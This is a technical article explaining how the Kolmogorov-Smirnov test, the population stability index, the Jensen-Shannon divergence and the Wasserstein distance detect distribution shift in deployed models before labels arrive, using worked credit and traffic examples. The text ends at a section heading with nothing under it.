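# Detecting distribution shift without labels: the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, PSI, Jensen-Shannon, Wasserstein and MMD compared

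## What can be checked before the labels arrive?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build and test a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. It may make the model's predictions less accurate. The direct way to check is to compare the predictions with the true outcomes, called labels, but labels often arrive late. Until they do, the people who run the model can compare recent inputs or predictions with older ones. Five statistics for doing so are the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, the population stability index (PSI), the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the Wasserstein distance and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

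In lending, labels can take a year to arrive. Suppose a bank's model uses an applicant's age, income and debts to estimate the probability of default within a year. Under the Basel rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a borrower is in default when a debt is more than 90 days overdue or when the bank thinks full repayment is unlikely. By the first criterion, even a borrower who never pays a monthly instalment isn't in default until about four months after taking the loan. The bank cannot count a January loan as good until the following January, though it has the application form from the first day.

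Label delays vary considerably by field. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) reports delays of 12 to 36 months in consumer credit and 30 to 180 days in fraud detection. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives several days for most card transactions, months to years for insurance claims and sometimes years for clinical predictions. Even when labels arrive quickly, deploying a new model adds to the delay. *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts* (Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues) reports that at the bank BGL BNP Paribas, labels typically take 10 days to arrive and a new model takes another 28 days to deploy, so at least 38 days pass between a transaction and the first model that could have learned from it.

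An alarm that depends on labels is subject to this delay too. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulated mental-health classifier with an alarm that goes off when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, falls by more than 5%. When labels arrived instantly, the alarm went off soon after the classifier began to degrade, but with realistic delays of months to years, it didn't go off before the simulation ended.

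Every check without labels compares a reference sample, which represents normal operation, with a current sample, the latest day's or week's data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) takes the reference sample from held-out test data or from an earlier period of acceptable performance. A statistic T measures how much the two samples differ, and the monitor raises an alarm when T exceeds a threshold c. For the bank, the reference sample might be 20,000 applications from the quarter before launch, and the current sample the 800 that came in this week.

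The choice of reference sample affects which shifts can be detected. A bank that compares each week's applicants only with the previous week's may find small differences every time, even if its applicants change greatly over two years. Comparing each week with a fixed reference sample makes that gradual change visible, but it also picks up seasonal swings.

### Three kinds of shift

Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. The differences that matter to a model fall into three kinds.

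- Covariate shift: P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. The bank starts advertising to students and gets younger applicants, but a 22-year-old with a given income and given debts is exactly as risky as before.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, give the example of flu season, when more patients have flu but the illness looks the same in those who have it.
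- Concept shift: P(Y|X) changes. The economy turns, and applicants with the same incomes and debts as last year's default more often.

Terminology varies, and many authors write "drift" for "shift". *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) uses "concept drift" for any change in the distribution, "virtual drift" for a change in P(X) and "real drift" for a change in P(Y|X).

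Label shift is easy to underrate because it normally changes both P(X) and P(Y|X), but by different amounts. In an invented example, 60% of defaulters and 20% of repayers have low incomes, and the overall default rate doubles from 5% to 10%. The share of low-income applicants then rises from 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 22% to 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 24%. Among those applicants, the default rate rises from 0.03/0.22, about 14%, to 0.06/0.24, or 25%. A check on incomes therefore has a change of only two percentage points to detect, while a model that keeps the old risk estimate for this group underestimates its default rate by almost half.

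Faults in the data pipeline can look like changes in behaviour. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music-streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. If people listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them will leave. If a database join fails and the software fills the gaps with zeros, recorded activity can fall in the same way, although nobody's behaviour has changed. Comparing the recorded inputs alone cannot separate the two cases. For the model, the failed join is also a concept shift, because a recorded zero used to mean an inactive subscriber and now often means missing data.

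### Inputs or outputs

A monitor can compare the inputs X or the model's outputs f(X). Inputs may have hundreds of columns, or thousands of pixels in an image, while the output is often a single score or a short list of class probabilities. Their lower dimension makes outputs attractive, because two-sample comparisons are much better understood for a single variable than for many.

For label shift there is a firmer argument, which Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, take from earlier work by Lipton and colleagues on black-box shift detection (BBSD), the practice of testing a classifier's outputs for shift in place of its raw inputs. The chance that the classifier predicts class i is

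P(f(X) = i) = Σⱼ P(f(X) = i | Y = j) · P(Y = j).

Under label shift, the probability of each prediction given the true class stays fixed, because the inputs within each class keep their distribution. These probabilities form the classifier's confusion matrix. If the matrix is invertible, any change in P(Y) changes the distribution of predictions. With two classes this is a mild condition, because the model only has to flag actual defaulters at a different rate from actual repayers.

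Outside label shift, the inputs can change without a visible change in the model's outputs. Many inputs map to the same score, and if the bank's applicants become both younger and richer, the two effects on the score may cancel. Rabanser and colleagues grant that such cases are trivial to construct, but speculate that they may be exceedingly unlikely without an adversary. Testing the inputs has the opposite weakness, because a large change in a column that the model barely uses will still raise an alarm.

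### What no check without labels can detect

Neither choice helps against a pure concept shift, one in which P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not. The proof is short. Write P for probabilities in the reference period and Q for probabilities in the current one, take any set A of possible outputs, and let B be the set of inputs that the fixed model f maps into A. Then

Q(f(X) ∈ A) = Q(X ∈ B) = P(X ∈ B), since the inputs have the same distribution in both periods;

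P(X ∈ B) = P(f(X) ∈ A), since the model is the same.

The outputs therefore have the same distribution before and after the concept shift, as the inputs do. A test with a 5% false alarm rate will go off in 5% of checks, however large the shift or the samples.

The argument applies to any f computed from the inputs by a fixed rule, not only to predictions. Examples are a model's confidence and a second model's estimate of the first one's error. For such error estimates in models that rank shares, *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves that no summary detects a strict concept shift better than chance. Disagreement between several models is also a function of X as long as the models stay fixed, so in the pure case the proof rules out Solozobov's suggestion that concept shift may show up as such disagreement.

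Solozobov's experiment on 1.37 million loans from the lending platform Lending Club illustrates the limit. Solozobov changed the outcomes but not the inputs, and every label-free measure stayed exactly the same in every time window. This was expected, because none of the measures uses the outcomes, and Solozobov presents the result as a check on the structure of the method rather than as a discovery.

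In practice, P(X) and P(Y|X) often change together. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) lists two detectable cases, a change in P(X) alone and a change in both. But when both change, the alarm comes from the change in P(X), and the bank can't use the size of that change to estimate how far P(Y|X) has moved. For that, it needs at least partial information about outcomes, such as the number of borrowers who miss their first payments.

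### Could the difference be chance?

Two samples from the same distribution usually differ by chance, so T is almost never zero. A two-sample test checks whether T is larger than chance would explain. Its starting assumption, the null hypothesis, is that both samples come from the same distribution. The p-value is the probability of getting a T at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. The monitor raises an alarm when the p-value is at or below a level α chosen beforehand, often 0.05.

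A test's false positive rate is how often it raises an alarm when nothing has changed, and a valid test keeps this at or below α. Its power is how often it raises an alarm when a given shift is present. Power depends on the shift and on the amount of data. Hinder and colleagues note that 100 observations are enough for some data streams and 10,000 are too few for others. For any sample size, some shifts are too small to detect reliably. Hinder and colleagues therefore concentrate on controlling false alarms, and for the same reason the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that nothing has changed. *DOMIC* (2026), which concerns changes in the dependence between variables, makes a similar point about tests of whether the order of the data matters: a failure to reject "carries no positive content".

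For some statistics a formula gives the p-value. A permutation test gives one for any statistic, by simulating a world in which the origin of each observation makes no difference:

1. Compute T for the actual reference sample, of size n, and the actual current sample, of size m.
2. Pool all n + m observations and discard the record of which sample each came from.
3. Shuffle the pool, call the first n observations "reference" and the other m "current", and compute T again.
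4. Repeat step 3 many times, say 999.
5. Count the shuffles with a T at least as large as the actual one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1.

If 12 of the 999 shuffles match or exceed the actual T, the p-value is 13/1000 = 0.013. The 1 added to both counts is for the actual arrangement, which is also one of the possible arrangements. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) discusses this correction. Without it, a run in which no shuffle reached the actual T would give a p-value of zero, which no finite amount of data can justify.

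The method works because, under the null hypothesis, every way of splitting the pool into two samples is equally likely. The actual T is then one draw among a thousand, and it lands in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the result for any statistic that the analyst fixes before looking at the data, which rules out trying five statistics and keeping the smallest p-value.

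For example, suppose the reference ages are 31, 34 and 40, the current ages are 45, 52 and 58, and T is the absolute difference between the two means. There are 20 ways to split six people into a reference group and a current group of three each. Only the actual split and the same split with the groups swapped give a difference this large, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.1, and it would still be 0.1 if the current applicants were all over 90.

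Shuffling assumes that the observations are independent, or at least exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter. Production data often break this assumption. If one customer accounts for 50 of this week's transactions, shuffling scatters those 50 across both groups, so the shuffled samples look more alike than two real weeks would, and the false alarm rate exceeds the nominal 5%. With enough history, the threshold can instead be set by null calibration, which computes T between the reference sample and each of many past weeks known to be normal, then places the threshold near the top of those values.

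### A distance and a test

Much of the confusion about the five statistics comes from mixing up the size of a difference, which a distance measures, with whether the difference could be due to chance, which a test assesses. Some of the five are not distances in the strict mathematical sense, but all of them measure how far apart two distributions are. Hinder and colleagues separate size from chance in their general scheme for drift detectors, where one stage computes a dissimilarity and a later stage puts it on a common scale, often as a p-value.

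Suppose that half the applicants in the reference period rented their homes and 51% do now, a distance of one percentage point. With 100 current applicants, chance alone typically moves the share by about five points, so it could easily explain the change. With a million, chance typically moves the share by only about a twentieth of a point, so it can't plausibly explain the change. The distance is one point in both cases, and whether a shift of that size harms the model is a separate question.

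The names add to the confusion, since "Kolmogorov-Smirnov" refers to both a distance and the test that uses it. PSI usually comes with a fixed cut-off, such as 0.2, and no p-value. A dashboard that shows a PSI of 0.05 in green beside a KS p-value of 0.001 in red may look contradictory, but both can be right if the difference is real but small.

It is misleading to use a p-value to judge how large a shift is, or a distance to judge whether chance could explain it. Eck and colleagues, in a 2022 study cited by Solozobov, ran KS tests on supply-chain models in use and found that every result was highly significant but none was operationally meaningful. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, the monitor compared the Jensen-Shannon divergence of each of 22 features with a cut-off of 0.1. Sampling noise alone pushed some features above the cut-off, even at baseline, and the alerts were unrelated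 to the size of the actual drift. The false positive rate of a fixed cut-off on a distance is unknown until someone works out how much the distance varies by chance at the sample size in use.

The running example compares a reference distribution, the standard normal N(0,1), with a current distribution, N(0.2,1). The first is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the second is the same curve moved to the right by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the variable is applicants' age, with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10 in the reference period, current applicants are 42 on average. The two curves overlap so much that knowing one applicant's age barely helps to identify the period. Both distributions have exact formulas, so each of the five statistics has one true value for this pair once an analyst has fixed its settings. Only the estimates and the p-values vary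 with the number of applicants. The pair describes only P(X), so all five statistics would be the same whether a new advertising campaign or a faulty date-of-birth field had moved the ages in this way.

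## How do the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and the Wasserstein distance work?

Both statistics compare cumulative distribution functions (CDFs). A sample's CDF gives, for each value x, the share of observations at or below x. Write F for the CDF of the reference sample, with n observations, and G for the CDF of the current sample, with m. Each is a staircase from 0 to 1. F rises by 1/n at every reference observation and G by 1/m at every current one. The KS statistic D is the largest vertical gap between the staircases, and the Wasserstein distance W1 is the area between them:

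D = maxₓ |F(x) − G(x)|

W1 = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

Suppose five reference applicants are 25, 32, 38, 44 and 51 years old, and five current applicants are 29, 36, 45, 52 and 58. The two groups' empirical distribution functions change only at these ten ages, so the nine intervals between them are enough to compute both statistics.

| Ages | F | G | Gap | Width in years | Gap × width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
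| 25 to 29 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 29 to 32 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 32 to 36 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 36 to 38 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 38 to 44 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 44 to 45 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 45 to 51 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 51 to 52 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 52 to 58 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 |

The largest gap is D = 0.4. At age 44, for instance, F has reached 80% and G only 40%. The last column adds up to W1 = 6 years.

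### From D to a p-value

D depends only on the order of the observations, so it can be computed from the sequence R C R C R R C R C C, which lists the ten applicants by ascending age, with R for reference and C for current. *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values…* (Viehmann, 2021) uses this fact to calculate exact p-values. If both samples come from the same continuous distribution, all 252 possible sequences of five Rs and five Cs are equally likely. D is below 0.4 only when each successive pair of letters contains one R and one C, which happens in 2⁵ = 32 sequences. The other 220 give a D of at least 0.4, the value observed here, so the p-value is 220/252, or about 0.87, which is no evidence of a shift.

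The same count would apply to incomes, debts or any other continuous variable, so the KS test is distribution-free, meaning that its threshold doesn't depend on the data's distribution. For the same reason, a transformation that preserves order doesn't affect the test, as *Some notes on biasedness and unbiasedness of two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (2011) points out. For example, a bank gets the same D from incomes as from their logarithms.

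For larger samples, Viehmann treats each sequence as a path on a grid, with a step to the right for every reference observation and a step up for every current one. D is then the path's greatest departure from the diagonal, and a short recursion counts the paths that stay closer than that. SciPy, a widely used Python library, attempts an exact p-value when both samples have fewer than 10,000 observations. Otherwise it relies on a large-sample approximation, which for two samples goes back to Smirnov:

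p ≈ 2(e^(−2λ²) − e^(−8λ²) + e^(−18λ²) − …), where λ = D·√(nm/(n+m)).

Near p = 0.05 only the first term matters. Solving 2e^(−2λ²) = 0.05 gives λ = √(ln 40 / 2) ≈ 1.36, so the test raises an alarm at the 5% level when

D > 1.36·√((n+m)/(nm)).

For the bank's 20,000 reference applications and 800 current ones, the threshold is 0.049. An unlimited reference sample would lower it only to 0.048, because nearly all the noise comes from the smaller sample.

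The formula is less reliable in small samples. Viehmann quotes the statistician J. L. Hodges, who in the 1950s found it "highly inaccurate" when one sample had 12 observations and the other had 13 to 18. D can also take only a few values when samples are small. With five observations on each side, D = 0.8 has an exact p-value of 0.079, and the next possible value, D = 1, has a p-value of 0.008. A nominal 5% test therefore raises an alarm only when the samples don't overlap at all, and its real false positive rate is 0.8%.

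*Some notes on biasedness* proves that when the sample sizes are unequal, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is biased at some significance levels, meaning that certain shifts make an alarm less likely than no shift at all. In one of its examples, a 5% test detects a real difference only 4.5% of the time. This matters little in practice, since a test with 4.5% power is useless against that shift anyway, but it shows that "distribution-free" refers to the test's false-alarm rate and does not guarantee its power.

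### Ties and discrete variables

The counting argument assumes that no two observations are equal. Ages in whole years, numbers of dependants and yes/no fields break it. Software has to count every observation at a tied value before measuring the gap there, or D will depend on the arbitrary order of the tied observations.

Even when D is computed correctly, the standard p-values are too large for discrete data. *Nested sampling cross-checks using order statistics* (2020), which uses the one-sample version of the test, describes them as conservative. A yes/no field is the extreme case, because D is then just the difference between the two samples' shares of "no". If half the answers are "yes" and the samples are large, the 1.36 threshold lies 2.7 standard errors from zero, so false alarms occur in 0.7% of checks instead of 5%. If only a tenth are "yes", the threshold lies 4.5 standard errors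 from zero, and false alarms fall to about six in a million checks. The test therefore also misses real shifts that a proper 5% test would detect.

A permutation test handles ties because shuffling the pooled data reproduces them. *The power of visualizing distributional differences* (2024) describes a permutation version of the KS test that works for small samples and non-continuous distributions. *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) reports that this version is exact and has a power guarantee similar to that of the classical test. CRAN's *Package 'KSgeneral'* documents R software that calculates two-sample p-values without shuffling when observations repeat. A monitoring tool can also switch to a different test. In small data sets, Evidently AI's tool defaults to a chi-squared test for numerical columns with five or fewer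 distinct values.

### The Wasserstein distance as transport

Another name for W1, the earth mover's distance, comes from a second definition. Picture each sample as a pile of soil spread along the age axis, with a fifth of the soil at each applicant's age. W1 is the smallest average distance that the soil must travel to turn one pile into the other. For two samples of equal size, the best plan sorts both and moves the youngest to the youngest, the second youngest to the second youngest and so on:

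W1 = (1/n)·Σᵢ |x₍ᵢ₎ − y₍ᵢ₎|,

where x₍ᵢ₎ and y₍ᵢ₎ are the i-th smallest values. In the example the moves are 4, 4, 7, 8 and 7 years, which add up to 30, and 30/5 = 6 years, the same as the area. An even quicker check is the example in SciPy's documentation, where 0, 1 and 3 move to 5, 6 and 8, and the distance is 5.

*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) proves that the two definitions always agree by considering how much soil must cross each age t. A share F(t) of the soil starts at or below t, and a share G(t) must end up there, so every plan moves at least |F(t) − G(t)| across t. Adding up these amounts over all ages gives the area between the CDFs, so every plan needs at least that much movement. Moving the soil in sorted order needs exactly that much, because all the soil that crosses a given age moves in the same direction.

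When the samples differ in size, the sorted values no longer pair up one to one, and quantiles replace them. Let F⁻¹(u) be the age that a share u of the reference applicants do not exceed, and G⁻¹(u) the same for current applicants. Then

W1 = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)| du.

In the example, W1 equals the difference between the mean ages, 44 − 38 = 6. *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs* (De Angelis and Gray, 2021) shows that this equality holds whenever every quantile of one distribution is above the corresponding quantile of the other. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) derives that W1 is always at least as large as the difference in means. It can be much larger. For example, if the bank gains equal numbers of very young and very old applicants, the mean age may stay the same while W1 rises.

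### Units and normalisation

D is a difference between two shares, so it has no units and lies between 0 and 1. W1 has the units of the variable and no upper limit. Measuring age in months instead of years multiplies W1 by 12, and taking the logarithm of income changes it less predictably. The units make W1 easier to interpret for a single column, because a loan officer can understand "applicants are on average two years older". They also make W1 hard to compare across a hundred columns, and Evidently AI's *Which test is the best?* (2022) gives the example of one feature in grams and another in years.

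The usual way to stop W1 depending on a column's units is to divide it by the standard deviation of the reference sample. The normalised distance is the average move in standard deviations, so it stays the same whether the bank records ages in years or months. It is undefined for a column that was constant in the reference period, because the standard deviation is then zero. The alarm threshold is a choice about what size of shift matters. Evidently AI uses the normalised distance by default for numerical columns in data sets of more than 1,000 observations, with an alarm at 0.1. For smaller data sets it uses the KS test, which it considers too sensitive for large samples. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) sets its threshold for a normalised Wasserstein distance at 5%.

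### Both statistics on the running example

For N(0,1) against N(0.2,1), the gap between the CDFs is Φ(x) − Φ(x − 0.2), where Φ is the standard normal CDF. The gap widens as long as the reference curve's density is the higher of the two and narrows afterwards, so it is largest where the two bell curves cross, halfway between their means at x = 0.1. There

D = Φ(0.1) − Φ(−0.1) = 2Φ(0.1) − 1 ≈ 0.080.

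Among reference applicants, 54% are 41 or younger, compared with 46% of current applicants. This gap gives a D of 0.08, which is above the bank's threshold of 0.049, although the D of any actual week will vary around 0.08.

Every quantile of the current distribution is exactly 0.2 standard deviations above the corresponding reference quantile, so the normalised W1 is 0.2. If the standard deviation is ten years, W1 is two years before normalisation.

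If the mean moves further, W1 keeps growing in proportion to the shift, while D levels off towards 1. A shift of four standard deviations gives W1 = 4 and D = 0.95, and a shift of eight gives W1 = 8 but raises D by less than 0.05. Simulations in *Choosing Univariate Drift Detection Methods*, part of the documentation for NannyML, another monitoring tool, show the same pattern.

### Why W1 needs a threshold of its own

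W1 has no fixed critical value like the KS test's 1.36. Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi explain why in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (2015). When nothing has changed and the samples are large, the difference F − G, multiplied by √(nm/(n+m)), behaves like a Brownian bridge, a random curve that starts and ends at zero. The data's distribution only stretches or squeezes parts of this curve horizontally, which changes the area between the curve and zero but not the curve's largest distance from zero. The largest gap therefore varies by chance in the same way for every continuous variable, while the area's variation depends on the data's distribution.

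Normalising W1 removes the effect of the variable's units but not the effect of its distribution's shape. For two unshifted samples of 1,000 each, large-sample theory gives an average normalised W1 of about 0.058 if the variable is normal and 0.049 if it is uniform, so the same table of critical values cannot be used for both.

The threshold has to come from the data instead. Ramdas and colleagues mention the permutation test and the bootstrap, which draws new samples with replacement from the observed data and recomputes the statistic each time. In a permutation test on the ten ages above, 188 of the 252 possible splits into two groups of five give a W1 of 6 years or more, so the p-value is about 0.75. The smallest W1 that any split can give is 5.2 years, so almost all of the observed 6 years is unavoidable with so few people. *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (2026) recommends the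 permutation baseline because the shuffled samples have the same sizes and the same pool of values as the real ones, so they show how large W1 is without any shift.

W1 can be calibrated with less computation by comparing it with a single earlier value. DataEval, a toolkit for checking data sets, divides the distance between training and operational data by the distance between training and validation data, and raises an alarm when the ratio exceeds 1.4. The ratio has no units, but it is sensitive to sample size. DataEval's usage example has 200 training, 100 validation and 50 operational observations. Since the average distance without shift grows roughly with √(1/n + 1/m), the smaller operational batch alone would raise a typical ratio to about 1.3. Using validation and operational samples of equal size would avoid this, though a single baseline value is still a noisy guide to the distances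 that chance alone can produce.

Ramdas and colleagues also construct a distribution-free Wasserstein test. It replaces each reference value with the share of current observations at or below it, which for the five reference ages gives 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. If nothing has changed, these shares should be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, and the test measures their Wasserstein distance from the uniform distribution. One table of thresholds then works for every continuous variable. But the result, like D, depends only on ranks, so it no longer measures how many years the applicants' ages have shifted.

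### The KS distance as a measure of harm

Tonguz and Taschin (2025), in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, propose using D itself, rather than the p-value, to measure how badly a shift will hurt a model. Their model controls the traffic lights at an intersection in Orem, Utah. They trained it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, in a simulator that reproduced the traffic between 7 and 8 on a Tuesday morning. They then compared how vehicles were divided among eight phases in that hour and in other traffic. A phase is a group of movements that get a green light together.

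For real traffic at three other times of the same day, performance fell as D rose. The average travel time was 74 seconds in the training hour, 221 seconds at D = 0.032 and 635 seconds at D = 0.069. The number of vehicles had also changed, so we can't tell how much of the increase was due to the shift. In a larger experiment, Tonguz and Taschin combined seven phase distributions with 13 traffic volumes. On average, an increase of 0.02 in D lengthened travel times by 42% and reduced throughput, the share of vehicles that got across within the hour, by 3.7%. An extra 500 vehicles an hour had a larger effect, lengthening travel times by 76% and reducing throughput by 4.3%. Tonguz and Taschin suggest that a transport department could stop using the model at D = 0.04, where travel time roughly doubles.

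The link between shift and harm is convincing for this intersection, but the numbers should be treated with caution. Tonguz and Taschin define D with CDFs, but their formula for traffic takes the largest difference in any single phase's share. If three phases each lose 0.02 of the traffic and the next three each gain 0.02, the largest difference in shares is 0.02, while the largest cumulative gap is 0.06. The cumulative gap would also depend on how engineers happen to number the phases. The scale of D is also unclear, since it reaches 0.6 in the description of the larger experiment but 0.12 in an appendix. The smaller figure is more plausible, because a steady throughput loss of 3.7% for each 0.02 increase in D would reduce throughput to zero before D reached 0.6.

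The training hour had 3,978 vehicles. If drivers arrived independently, the share of a phase that carries a quarter of the traffic would typically differ by about 0.01 between two such hours by chance alone, which is half of the 0.02 step. Tonguz and Taschin argue that D suits traffic better than W1 because one overloaded phase can block an intersection, but they leave the comparison with W1 to future work. Their cut-off of 0.04 applies to one model at one intersection. D in the running example is twice that, but the bank can't tell from the traffic results whether its model would perform worse.

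## How do the population stability index and the Jensen-Shannon divergence work?

PSI and the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) both sort observations into bins and compare the share of each sample that falls into each bin. A bin can be a range of ages or a category such as "renter". Neither statistic depends on the order of the bins, so both suit unordered categories, for which the KS statistic and the Wasserstein distance make little sense. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the ways to apply for a loan: in a branch, online, by phone or after a marketing call. The drawback is that both statistics also ignore how far apart the bins are. If all age bands hold equal shares at first, moving 5% of applicants from the youngest band to the next one changes PSI exactly as much as moving them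 to the oldest.

### Two statistics from one divergence

Write pᵢ for the share of the reference sample in bin i, qᵢ for the share of the current sample, and B for the number of bins. PSI and JSD both build on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ·ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The ratio pᵢ/qᵢ measures the strength of the evidence that an applicant from bin i belongs to the reference period rather than the current one. KL(P‖Q) averages the logarithm of this ratio over the reference applicants. It is zero if every bin has the same share in both periods and positive otherwise. KL(Q‖P) averages the logarithm of the inverse ratio, qᵢ/pᵢ, over the current applicants, and usually has a different value.

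PSI removes the asymmetry by adding the two directions:

PSI = KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P) = Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)·ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

JSD removes it by comparing each distribution with their average, A, whose shares are aᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2:

JSD = ½·KL(P‖A) + ½·KL(Q‖A)

Suppose that 50% of the bank's reference applicants rented their homes, 30% had a mortgage and 20% owned outright, and that the current shares are 40%, 30% and 30%.

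| Housing | p | q | ln(p/q) | PSI term | a | JSD term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.223 | 0.022 | 0.45 | 0.0028 |
| Mortgage | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Owned outright | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.405 | 0.041 | 0.25 | 0.0050 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 0.063 | 1 | 0.0078 |

The two KL divergences are 0.030 and 0.032, which add up to the PSI of 0.063. No bin's contribution to the PSI can be negative, so an analyst can easily see which bin contributes most. Here the outright owners do, because their share changed by the same ten points as the renters' share but from a smaller base.

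The square root of JSD, the Jensen-Shannon distance, is 0.088 in this example. Many tools report the distance rather than the divergence, and the two need very different cut-offs. A JSD of 0.1 corresponds to a PSI of at least 0.8, while a distance of 0.1 corresponds to a PSI of about 0.08.

JSD also depends on the base of the logarithm. Its maximum is ln 2, about 0.69, with natural logarithms and 1 with base-2 logarithms. Switching from natural to base-2 logarithms divides the divergence by ln 2 and raises the distance in the housing example from 0.088 to 0.106. With a cut-off of 0.1 on the distance, a tool that uses base 2 would therefore raise an alarm on these data, while one that uses natural logarithms would not. SciPy's function returns the distance and uses natural logarithms unless the user sets another base.

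### Choosing the bins

Continuous variables must first be divided into bins, and the choice of bins can determine whether a shift is detected. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) gives an example with ten bins that each originally held 10% of applicants. The shares now alternate between 5% and 15%, which gives a PSI of 0.275, a large shift by the usual rule. Merging neighbouring bins in pairs leaves five bins that each held 20% originally and still do, so the PSI is zero. In general, merging bins never increases PSI or JSD, so splitting them never decreases either.

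Finer bins also add noise. For credit models, Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures for Credit Risk Model*, suggest 10 to 20 bins, with at least five expected observations per bin in each sample and preferably ten. They prefer bins that each hold the same share of the reference sample, because equal-width bins work badly for skewed variables. If the bank divided incomes into ten equal ranges up to its highest earner, nearly all applicants might fall in the first. The bank should also leave the outermost bins open-ended, so that a new applicant older than anyone in the reference sample still falls in a bin.

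PSI is infinite if a bin is empty in only one of the two samples. For example, if a bin holds 1% of the reference sample and none of the current one, ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) is infinite, and so is PSI. This can happen without any shift. In a simulation by du Pisanie and colleagues, the distribution of the outstanding balance stayed the same, but its PSI was infinite because a rare category had members in only one sample. JSD stays finite because the average share aᵢ is zero only if the bin is empty in both samples. The 1% bin adds ½ × 0.01 × ln 2 ≈ 0.0035 to JSD.

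The usual remedy for PSI is to replace the zero with a small constant, but the choice of constant affects the result. In the 1% bin, a constant of 0.0001 produces a PSI term of 0.046, and a constant of 0.00000001 produces 0.138. Only the second exceeds the common cut-off of 0.1, although the data are the same.

*Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* compares 1,000 draws from a normal distribution with 50, 100 or 1,000 draws from the same distribution or a shifted one, using bins that software chose automatically. PSI could be computed in only 4 of 1,800 runs. The proposed fix adds one imaginary observation, spread equally over all the bins, to the shares inside the logarithm. This keeps the index finite when bins are empty and makes little difference in well-filled bins. Using fewer, fuller bins avoids most of the problem.

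### How large are PSI and JSD by chance?

For small differences between the shares, ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) is close to (pᵢ − qᵢ)/pᵢ. Putting this into the formula for PSI gives

PSI ≈ Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²/pᵢ.

Each KL divergence contributes half of this sum. For JSD, the gap between either distribution and their average is only half as wide, so its square is a quarter as large. Each of the two divergences to the average is therefore about ½ × ¼ = ⅛ of the sum, and so is their mean:

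JSD ≈ PSI/8.

In the housing example, PSI is 8.04 times JSD, even though two of the shares moved by ten points.

Now suppose that nothing has changed, and that the reference sample has n observations and the current sample m. The difference between the two observed shares in bin i then has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)·(1/n + 1/m). Dividing by pᵢ and adding up over the bins gives PSI's average value without a shift, (B − 1)·(1/n + 1/m). In large samples the differences are also approximately normal, so the whole distribution is known:

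PSI ≈ (1/n + 1/m)·χ², JSD ≈ ⅛·(1/n + 1/m)·χ²,

where χ² stands for a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom. With ten bins, a chi-square variable exceeds 16.9 in 5% of cases. For the bank's 20,000 reference applications and 800 current ones, 1/n + 1/m is 0.0013. PSI is then about 0.012 on average when nothing has changed, and a 5% test raises an alarm above 0.022. The corresponding threshold for JSD is 0.0027.

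With thresholds set this way, PSI and JSD are nearly the same test. When the shift is small, PSI is about eight times JSD, and their thresholds differ by the same factor, so they exceed their thresholds on almost the same data sets. They differ mainly when some bins are nearly empty, because PSI's logarithm gives those bins much more weight.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu present the chi-square result for JSD as new, but researchers who used JSD to segment DNA sequences knew it much earlier. *DNA Segmentation as A Model Selection Process* (2001) derives it by showing that JSD multiplied by twice the total number of observations is a likelihood-ratio statistic, and notes that others had already reached the same conclusion. *Simplifying the mosaic description of DNA sequences* includes the factor of ln 2 that base-2 logarithms require.

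### The 2026 simulations

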